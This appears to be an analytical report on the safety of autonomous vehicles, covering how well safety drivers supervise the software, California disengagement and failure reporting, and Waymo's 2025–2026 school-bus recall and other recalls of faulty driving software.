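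Outsiders would need crash rates with and without the monitors, on similar roads and with the same software, to tell how much the monitors help. Tesla does not appear to have published these rates. The number of monitor interventions would also be useful.

### Can developers make human supervision work better?

The NTSB says that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Waymo reached a similar conclusion, and says that early tests of systems that relied on human intervention convinced it to aim for Level 4. It still uses safety drivers in testing, because without them new software would run on public roads with nobody able to take over.

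Driver monitoring is the remedy most clearly connected to the Tempe crash. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Such a system would almost certainly have flagged the driver's 26.5-second look away, more than 20 minutes before the crash. In the experiment by Victor and colleagues, reminders kept people's eyes on the road, but more than a quarter still crashed. This suggests that monitoring can stop drivers from watching television but cannot measure whether they are ready to act.

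Uber also went back to two-person crews, with the operator in the passenger seat recording events and serving as a second observer. The NTSB supported this change, and the laboratory finding about people whose only task is monitoring makes it plausible that a second person helps. But neither the NTSB's support nor that finding shows how often two-person crews catch problems compared with single drivers. Two people can also both become complacent, especially if each assumes the other is watching.

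Shorter shifts have good support in general research on vigilance. Mackworth found that people kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Uber cut time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a mandatory break after two. That should reduce fatigue, but two hours is much longer than the 20 or 30 minutes in which attention fell in vigilance experiments. These limits would not have prevented the Tempe crash either, because the driver had been behind the wheel for only about 45 minutes and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

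**Injected test faults** would deal more directly with the problem that safety drivers have almost no errors to catch. Airport security staff already see fake weapons in some X-ray images, which keeps them alert and shows how many they miss. A developer could similarly stage errors on a closed course or add harmless ones on the road, such as a missed turn signal. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster if they had already done so earlier in the same experiment, which suggests that practice helps. However, drivers who expect staged errors may hesitate when a real one occurs, so the tests must never get them used to waiting before they respond.

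Injected faults would let developers replace the assumed percentages in the four-step calculation with measured ones, even if the faults did not improve drivers' attention. If drivers caught 45 of 50 injected faults, their true catch rate would probably be between 78% and 97%, at least for faults of that kind. No developer seems to have published such a test with its own safety drivers.

Developers can also rely less on the safety driver. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and removed the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. Driver boredom does not affect an independent braking system, which would also keep working after the developer removed the safety driver.

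## Disengagement records and intervention thresholds

Each takeover by a safety driver creates a record of a possible software error. From 2014, California required companies to report these records every year. The records can inform three decisions, each with its own intervention threshold: whether the driver should take over, whether the developer should hold back a release or keep the driver in the car, and whether to restrict a fleet already in service.

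### When the safety driver should take over

Companies publish little about when their safety drivers should take over. Waymo left the decision to its drivers' judgement in its 2021 San Francisco tests. A fixed limit, such as taking over whenever the car comes within a metre of a cyclist, would make the records more consistent, but it would be hard to follow in a dense city. Waymo rejects this kind of rule for its software, such as always staying 40 centimetres from other objects, because cars in cities routinely have to drive through tight spaces. A driver who waited for the car to cross a measured limit might also have too little time left to brake.

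### When to block a release or keep the driver

California requires a minimum mileage before a company can remove the driver, but does not appear to set a maximum failure rate. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the text of the 2026 rules, the 50,000-mile minimum for an ordinary car also applies before driverless testing. The minimum for heavy trucks is 500,000 miles, up to 400,000 of which can come from outside the state. The company must also report the previous year's system failures, collisions and hard braking. The DMV can refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk, but it has to decide for itself how many failures justify refusal.

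Waymo does not use a takeover rate as any of its twelve release criteria, whose numerical targets are private. Takeovers count indirectly, through the collisions that engineers predict would have happened without them. This seems better than counting every takeover equally, because one that prevented a serious crash matters more than 50 that prevented awkward stops.

### When to restrict a fleet

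A regulator may restrict a fleet after only a few events, even if nobody gets hurt. The California DMV can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury if driving continues while officials investigate.

The DMV used this power against Waymo on 11 November 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways. Potter's (2026) *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed section of US Route 101 on 5 November, and that another had tried to pass police slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. The Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May.

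Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The company says it will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so the restriction has in effect brought back safety drivers. To resume driverless service on freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The published conditions do not include a numerical pass mark.

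Before 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how the DMV worked around this in August 2023 by arranging for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire engine.

Companies can act sooner than regulators because they have their own logs, but they keep their intervention thresholds private. No developer seems to have published a figure, such as a number of near misses per million miles, at which its fleet would automatically return to the previous software.

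### What would have happened without the takeover

Engineers use counterfactual simulation to judge a takeover afterwards. They start from the recorded positions and speeds at the moment of the takeover and let the same software keep driving. A model controls the other road users, because the recording after the takeover shows how they reacted to the safety driver, not to the software. If the simulation ends in a collision, engineers estimate how severe it would have been.

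Favarò and colleagues do not explain how other road users behave in the simulations used to produce Waymo's predicted collision rate, although their behavior can determine the result.

Suppose a test car travelling at 10 metres per second starts to change lanes 12 metres in front of a car travelling at 15, and the safety driver steers back. In the simulation, the test car completes the lane change and keeps its speed. The other driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared, if at all.

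| Assumption about the driver behind | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| Never reacts | Collision at a closing speed of 5 m/s (11 mph) |
| Brakes after 2 seconds | Collision at a closing speed of 3.6 m/s (8 mph) |
| Brakes after 1 second | No collision, with 2.8 metres to spare |

The other driver has to start braking within about 1.6 seconds to avoid a collision. If 85% of drivers do so, 100 takeovers like this one should add 15 collisions to the prediction. Engineers who assume that everyone brakes after one second would add none. It is therefore better to run each takeover with a realistic range of reaction times and report a probability of collision. Engineers also need to use the same assumptions when comparing two versions of the software.

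In the cyclist example, if the simulated cyclists always rode straight on, the safety driver's takeover would look unnecessary. Managers might then tell drivers to wait longer before taking over near parked cars. Drivers would take over from the new version less often, and real cyclists would be in more danger.

California's new rules address part of this problem by requiring companies to report every takeover made in response to a system failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened without the takeover.

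### What California's disengagement reports show

The early reports cover relatively little driving. *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) describes an analysis of 621 disengagement reports from 2014 to 2018, covering 3.7 million miles. Companies reported more than 9 million test miles in the year ending November 2025 alone, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

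Published disengagement rates have improved. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) records that Waymo's miles per disengagement rose from 5,600 to 11,000 in a year. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives the lowest rate for 2019 as 76 disengagements per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. For 2020, The Robot Report lists one every 1,627 miles for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and one every 330 miles for Aurora.

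The latest annual figures come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026). The group was campaigning against a ballot measure backed by Uber, whose planned robotaxis use Nuro's technology, but it took the numbers from the DMV.

| Company | Test miles, 2025 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
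| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

At these rates, Nuro would have about 77 disengagements in a 50,000-mile test and Zoox would probably have one or none, yet both companies would meet California's minimum mileage for removing the driver.

The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, so the threefold difference in the table does not show that Zoox is three times as safe as Waymo. The reports also leave out driving under deployment permits. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, much of it carrying passengers. A company that already drives without a safety driver on familiar streets may keep its safety drivers for the places and conditions it finds hardest. Waymo's disengagement rate improved by less than a factor of two between the 2019 report and the 2025 figures, although the company went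 from testing to running a large driverless service in that time.

Researchers have had trouble establishing the causes of disengagements because companies describe them in their own words. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) used language-processing software to extract causes and effects from the 2014 to 2020 reports. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used an algorithm to group the 2023 descriptions by wording, then labelled each group by hand. These methods make large numbers of reports manageable, but they cannot recover a cause that a company left out or described vaguely.

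*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched disengagements from 2015 to 2019 with crash reports. Precaution by the operator was the most common cause of disengagements followed by a crash, with 19 cases (46%). Some disengagements mentioned in crash reports did not appear in the companies' disengagement reports. When the stated cause was a reckless road user, it was not always clear whether the human or the software had ended automated driving.

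### What companies have to report now

The California DMV's April 2026 rules ended disengagement reporting. The agency explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The rules instead require companies testing with a driver to file monthly reports of takeovers made in response to system failures, starting 120 days after the rules take effect. That would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day they were approved.

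A system failure is a malfunction, including degraded performance, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This definition should remove a lot of noise, but companies still have to decide which takeovers qualify. In the cyclist example, the new prediction module works as trained, so a company might classify a takeover near an opening car door as a precaution and leave it out. The 19 crashes that followed precautionary takeovers suggest that these situations are not always harmless, although some of those drivers may have been reacting to other people's mistakes.

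Companies must also report hard braking during tests on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Braking meets the threshold if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A car that slowed from 35 to 28 mph in slightly under 0.6 seconds would meet it. The dangerous update in the cyclist example would probably reduce the number of these reports.

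### Why the disengagement rate is a poor measure of safety

The first problem is how a disengagement is defined. California's old rule covered technology failures and takeovers needed for safe operation, but companies decided which takeovers were needed for safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also notes that the point at which the software hands back control may change. A company could halve its automatic disengagements by setting the software to keep driving at lower confidence, which might be more dangerous.

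Driving easier routes can improve the disengagement rate without a software change. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 5,000 miles in the city and one per 50,000 on freeways. If it drives half its miles on each, it averages about 9,000 miles per takeover. If it drives 90% of its miles on freeways, it averages about 26,000. The old reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so readers could not correct for the mix of roads.

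Safety drivers also differ in how readily they take over. A cautious driver may take over five times as often as a tolerant one in the same car. The tolerant driver produces a lower disengagement rate while exposing people to more risk, and a danger that a driver fails to notice adds no takeover to the record.

Publishing disengagement rates gives companies a reason to improve them, which they can do without falsifying anything. For example, a manager can send the cars to quieter streets or encourage drivers to give the software more time before taking over, and both choices can be reasonable for engineering purposes.

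The disengagement rate can also miss crashes that a safety driver has little chance of preventing. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study in which the most representative crash pattern was an automated car stopping suddenly and another vehicle hitting it. The safety driver may not realise that the stop is unnecessary until it is too late to avoid being hit from behind.

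### Comparing two versions within one company

Most of these objections are weaker when a company compares two versions of its own software. It can use the same routes, hours, instructions and definition of a safety-relevant takeover for both. It can also assign the versions to cars at random each day without telling the drivers which one they have. If takeovers are then more frequent with the new version, the software change is the most likely cause.

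Nuro's public figures show why these controls matter. The company averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. At the 2024 rate, it would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025 instead of 244, a difference too large to plausibly attribute to chance. But the figures cannot show whether the software became worse, the company moved to harder streets, or its drivers became more cautious.

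Suppose version A needs one safety-relevant takeover per 20,000 miles and version B one per 15,000. The table uses the same 80% power and 5% false alarm rate as the earlier calculations. Its last column is based on the pace of Waymo's 2025 test driving in California.

| What the developer knows beforehand | Test miles needed | Time at 3.3 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Version A's exact rate | 1.3 million with B | nearly 5 months |
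| Neither rate | 2.6 million with each version | about 19 months |

Over 1.3 million miles, A would average 65 takeovers and B about 87. If the developer releases a new version every six weeks, it can test B for only about 386,000 miles at this pace. Even if it knows A's rate exactly, it has only about a 35% chance of noticing the regression. A doubling in the takeover rate would take about 182,000 miles to notice, or less than three weeks. Takeover rates can therefore help a developer detect large regressions, but the lack of a noticeable increase does not prove that there are no smaller ones.

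The comparison can also miss a rare, severe fault. In 1.3 million miles, the test cars would encounter a cyclist swerving around an opening door only two or three times. If B mishandled every encounter and the driver took over each time, the total would rise by two or three takeovers, which is less than the typical chance variation of about nine. If B also eliminated 20 harmless takeovers, its overall takeover rate would look better than before.

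Conversely, B's additional takeovers might all come from overcautious stops, while A's include several that prevented serious collisions. Engineers therefore have to review individual takeovers and simulate the worrying ones. The developer should be willing to stop a release over one severe event, even if the overall rate has improved.

Outsiders will still find it hard to make this comparison under California's new rules. The monthly failure reports must include the date, time, location and cause of each event, but they don't have to include the software version. The DMV can ask for the version when it investigates an incident. Requiring it in every report, along with the miles driven on each version, would let the department check for regressions without waiting for an incident.

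## Recalls and investigations of faults found after release

Federal recall reports are among the few public documents that link a driving fault to a particular software version. In a December 2025 recall report, Waymo said that its cars had driven past stopped school buses and traced the behaviour to software released that August. This is probably the clearest public example of a dangerous update in a driverless fleet, although several of the school-bus incidents had other causes.

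### The release of 20 August 2025

Drivers in Texas and Georgia generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes cars that stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on before the lights stopped flashing or the arm retracted.

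The software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off. As in the cyclist example, the new predictions may still have been better on average.

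| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the driverless release | −33 |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet | about −7 |
| 22 September | First known event | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a hotfix | 38 |
| 5 November | The hotfix starts to go out | 44 |
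| 17 November | Every affected car has the hotfix | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report | 79 |

Waymo took eight weeks to correct the fault, and spent more than five of them recognising it and finding its cause before deciding to send out the hotfix. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 11 million miles before that decision. Waymo then took six days to validate the change and start the rollout, and another 12 to update every car.

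The recall report does not identify which check missed the fault. The August release presumably passed Waymo's traffic-law tests, possibly because a test ended once the car had stopped for the bus, before the fault could appear. The release would also have passed in a simulator that reported only collisions, since no real event ended in one.

The phased rollout lasted nearly four weeks, but it may have been unlikely to find the fault. Waymo knows of 12 citations and one uncited event from this behaviour in roughly 18 million miles driven between mid-September and mid-November. If 5% of the fleet had the release during the limited phase, those cars would have driven about 370,000 miles and had a 76% chance of no such event. Waymo has not published the real share, and the 13 events are probably an undercount, so the true chance of missing the fault could be much lower.

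### Who noticed

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the 22 September event, but staff recognised it only later as the first of its kind. In October, engineers analysed an increase in how often cars were passing stopped buses and found the fault.

A news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta led NHTSA to open its investigation 13 days before the hotfix decision. The car had come out beside a school bus and stopped, then driven around the front of the bus and along its left side while children were getting off. Waymo said the bus was blocking the driveway the car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

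The Atlanta incident also happened on 22 September, but it may not be the first event in the recall report, because Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and carried on, whereas the Atlanta car stopped and then drove around the bus.

Austin's school district (Austin ISD) had its own evidence, because it had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

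The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused. On 24 November, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had fixed the fault and planned a recall. Waymo's board decided on the recall eight days later. Outside pressure may well have hastened that decision, but every affected car already had the hotfix by then.

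### Other causes and conflicting counts

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* describes six times that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in the city between May and 11 November 2025. The newspaper obtained video of all six, and in at least three the car crossed a double yellow line to get around the bus. Waymo states in the recall report that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, but that release cannot explain the incidents that came before it.

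The published numbers look inconsistent partly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 12 citations | Those Waymo linked to the August fault, from 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| 19 passings | All those the Austin district had recorded by 20 November 2025 |
| 24 passings | The Austin total by mid-January 2026 |
| 6 passings, later 9 | The Atlanta total by 11 November 2025, and by late January 2026 |
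| 3,067 vehicles | Driverless-capable cars that Waymo included in the December 2025 recall |
| 2,895 vehicles | Cars covered by NHTSA's November 2026 query into that recall |

The two districts had reported 25 passings by mid-November. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August fault, which leaves at least 13 of the passings unlinked. Some of these may have had other causes, and others may have had the same cause but not led to a citation that Waymo identified.

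The first 19 school bus passings in Austin all happened before Waymo finished installing the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them from 19 August to 14 November. Five came after Waymo told the district about its software updates in a letter of 5 November, but the rollout had only begun that day, so the cars involved may still have had the old software. The district was right that the problem had continued, but these five passings are weak evidence that the new software had failed.

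The later incidents are stronger evidence. On 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, a Waymo car passed a school bus. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes a district official who said the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more incidents, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24. The count in late January was uncertain by one or two, because Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23 for Austin and the NTSB mentions another passing on 14 January.

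The drop from 3,067 vehicles to 2,895 has no public explanation. Some cars may have left the fleet between the recall and the query, but that is a guess.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

The passing of a school bus on 12 January 2026 involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. Just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car met an oncoming school bus on a four-lane road in Austin. The bus had its red lights on and both stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

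The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed it, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hit. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The November hotfix stopped the software from giving priority to clearing the way when the car should stay put for a school bus. It was not designed for the situation on 12 January, when the software was asking a human whether the bus had active signals at all. A test that replaced the human with a correct answer would have shown the car waiting properly, so engineers also need to test what happens when the answer is wrong. They could, for example, require a second person to confirm the answer before a car passes anything that might be a loading school bus.

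Waymo had also run a four-hour staged test in early December, bringing two cars to a district parking lot where staff provided seven buses from different manufacturers. A district official told Ekbatani that Waymo cars committed another two or three violations afterwards. Such a test can show whether a car recognises the lights and stop arms on different models of bus, but it includes little of the surrounding traffic that could cause errors in a prediction module, and it may not involve a remote assistant.

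### Whether the remedy worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was good enough. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" happened after the remedy date. The query could lead to another recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

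Most of the incidents with public dates, however, happened before 17 November 2025. The two districts reported 25 before then. At least seven followed in Austin, the last on 25 March 2026, when a car passed a bus that was loading children, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Atlanta's total had also risen by three by late January. NHTSA must therefore have counted incidents missing from the public lists, or left out some of the earlier ones. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency's summary shows eight Austin citations but marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

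The incident rate may have fallen even if most incidents came after the remedy, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose NHTSA counted 40 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November, and 60 in the roughly 35 school weeks since. The rate would have fallen by about 60%, from 4.4 a week to 1.7, but the cars would still be passing buses illegally.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). No independent source appears to have confirmed this. If true, it is fairly strong evidence of improvement. There were about 20 school weeks between late March and the query, and at Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 passings a week, there would have been about 30 in that city alone. By the 3/n rule, 20 weeks with none puts the upper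 limit on the rate at about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the earlier rate.

This assumes that Waymo's cars still meet as many Austin school buses as before, and that the district still sends a citation for every passing it records. If so, the November hotfix alone would not explain the later improvement, since passings continued for four months after the hotfix. The hotfix release also contained other changes to behaviour around school buses, so outsiders cannot tell which change helped.

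### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo has also argued that its cars handle school buses better than people do. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company made this claim about the November update. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that it repeated the claim in January and also cited thousands of school-bus encounters a week nationwide.

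Phil Koopman, a researcher on self-driving car safety, disagrees. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

The disagreement depends on what share of the vehicles that met stopped school buses in Austin were Waymo cars, which Waymo has not published. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passings a year, or about 190 per school week. Waymo cars accounted for 1.5 a week in autumn 2025, or about 0.8% of the total. They therefore did better than the average driver if their share of the vehicles was above 0.8%, and worse if it was below. Koopman's estimate would be right if their share was about 0.08%.

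A police official told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. It would be unfair to conclude from this that Waymo learns more slowly than people do, because a ticketed human is one driver in one car, while Waymo's fleet covers as many miles as several thousand people, and even a very careful group of that size would collect some tickets. Still, Koopman points out that a human with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence, and suggests a points system that could force an automated fleet to stop or to avoid certain conditions.

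In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the exact software version in each incident, any involvement of remote assistance, and every relevant design change since March 2020. With those answers, investigators could calculate the rate of illegal passings for each software version.

### How other faults came to light

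Waymo filed two more recall reports in 2026, and neither names an update as the cause. Both cover vehicles going back to March 2022.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to drive through. It slowed down but did not stop. The same day, Waymo restricted its service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. No update was known to be at fault, so narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) made more sense than a rollback.

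NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns freeway work zones. One Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a work zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo imposed restrictions again and updated the software between 16 and 29 June.

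The work-zone events also conflict with the assumption, behind most of the earlier mileage calculations, that failures happen independently. Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. All the cars in a fleet have much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next one probably will too. A developer could drive for weeks without a failure, correctly calculate a low average rate, and then have seven failures in one day.

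The work-zone remedy may not have lasted. The Route 101 incident that contributed to California's freeway ban happened about 18 weeks after the last car received the update. It is not yet clear whether the incident involved the same fault or a new one.

Tesla withdrew and corrected a faulty update much faster in October 2021. On 23 October, it released a version of Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system in customers' cars. Owners soon reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked for no reason. Tesla went back to the previous version within about a day and released a corrected one on 25 October. It later recalled 11,704 cars and attributed the problem to a communication fault between two computer chips.

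| Case | Did an update introduce the fault? | What revealed it | First restriction or rollback | Time to complete the software fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Yes | Field monitoring, with separate reports from schools and the media | None in the recall report | 56 days from the first known event |
| Flooded roads | No update named | One car entering flood water | Same day | Unfinished after 16 days |
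| Freeway work zones | No update named | Cars entering closed ramps and lanes | After the 20 April review; again by the day after the May events | 79 days from the first event |
| Tesla, October 2021 | Yes | Owners' reports | About a day | Corrected version available after about 2 days |

Tesla was fast partly because of the kind of fault involved. Thousands of owners can notice a false alarm within hours, whereas a car that illegally passes a school bus may be empty or carry a passenger who doesn't know the law was broken. A sudden increase in false warnings is also easy to trace to the latest update. However, Tesla's customers were effectively doing part of the testing.

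Waymo restricted its service while it worked on repairs for the flood and work-zone faults, but refused to stop driving during school-bus hours in Austin. Freeways are relatively easy to avoid because they are on the map, while school buses travel all over the city at the busiest times of day. Still, Waymo had less drastic options than stopping during those hours, such as putting safety drivers in some cars or, as Koopman suggests, using online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

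The date of a recall does not reliably show when people were at risk. Waymo had updated every affected car before it filed the school-bus and work-zone reports. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes a longer delay between update and recall in an earlier case, involving cars that hit chains and gates. Waymo finished that software update on 26 December 2024, and the recall followed in May 2025.

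### Why recalls cannot give a catch rate

Four cases are too few for statistics, but collecting hundreds more would not show how often release checks catch dangerous updates. An update enters the public record only if it gets through the checks, someone notices the fault, and the company or a regulator treats it as a defect. Leaving aside the last step, the expected number of publicly known faults is

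known faults = D × (1 − c) × d

where D is the number of dangerous updates that engineers produce, c is the share that the checks stop, and d is the share of the remainder that someone later discovers. The public sees only the result. These three hypothetical companies would all have the same record:

| | Dangerous updates | Stopped before release | Reach the road | Discovered | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
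| Company A | 40 | 38 | 2 | 2 | 95% |
| Company B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Company C | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 20% |

Company C has the worst checks, and six of its dangerous updates are still undiscovered. If better monitoring found them, its record would look four times as bad, but its cars would become safer once engineers repaired the faults.

The school-bus incidents show how much the discovery of faults depends on how incidents are observed. Austin's total is much higher than Atlanta's, but Koopman notes that Austin's buses have automated cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. The difference may have little to do with how the cars drove in each city. If Waymo had introduced the same fault in a city without bus cameras, the company's own monitoring might have been the only source of evidence.

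Incidents also far outnumber recalls. In an earlier investigation of Waymo, from May 2024 to July 2025, NHTSA identified 367 incidents, including 109 crashes, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Waymo had issued three recalls between 2024 and the time of the school-bus recall. One recall can cover many incidents, and an incident need not involve a defect, so neither count can substitute for the other.

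Companies very rarely describe cases in which a check stopped a release. Tesla's October 2021 update is an exception. Before the release, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that internal testers had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights, and that Tesla was working on a fix. The company released the update about a day later, but the same round of testing had missed another regression, which caused the false collision warnings.

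This case does not establish a 50% catch rate, because the same version may have had other faults that nobody mentioned, and companies can choose which successes to announce. But it does show that a useful record would list every regression the developer found in a release candidate, the check that found it, and every regression that users or field monitoring found later.

### How a low crash rate and a dangerous regression can coexist

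In HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* (2026), Waymo claims 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Its chief safety officer told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution in December 2025 that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on which human drivers and roads it uses as a benchmark, but even half the claimed advantage would be substantial.

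These findings are consistent with the school-bus recall, because the August fault caused no collisions and so added nothing to the crash rate. Even one collision would have changed the rate little. The fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 14 injuries over that distance. If the fleet's normal rate is a tenth of that, it would have had about 1.4. Hitting a child getting off a bus would have raised the total to 2.4, still 83% below the human figure.

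Fleet statistics also combine many software versions. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. If the August release had doubled the crash rate over its 18 million miles, the combined rate over 118 million miles would have risen by only about 15%. A company could therefore accurately report a low combined crash rate while its current software crashed twice as often as the previous version. Koopman raises the same problem with the safe miles Waymo's cars drove before the school-bus incidents.

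Crash counts also leave out other kinds of harm. HeadTopics reports that during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights, one held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. A patient waiting for that emergency vehicle could have been seriously harmed without Waymo recording a crash.

Comparing a car's reaction with a human driver's may only partly show whether the car drove safely. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Blad reports that the child had minor injuries. Waymo says that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is good evidence that the car reacted quickly, although the human figure comes from Waymo's own model. But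 a careful driver might already have been going slower past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are supposed to behave in such places, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

Even accepting the points above, there is a serious argument that Waymo was right to keep driving in Austin. If its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, suspending them for eight hours a day would put some passengers into more dangerous human-driven cars. Whether the argument holds depends on how many trips would switch and how likely each illegal passing was to injure a child. Waymo says it considered how often people pass school buses before its board decided on a recall, but it has not published a calculation of the harm a temporary suspension would have caused.
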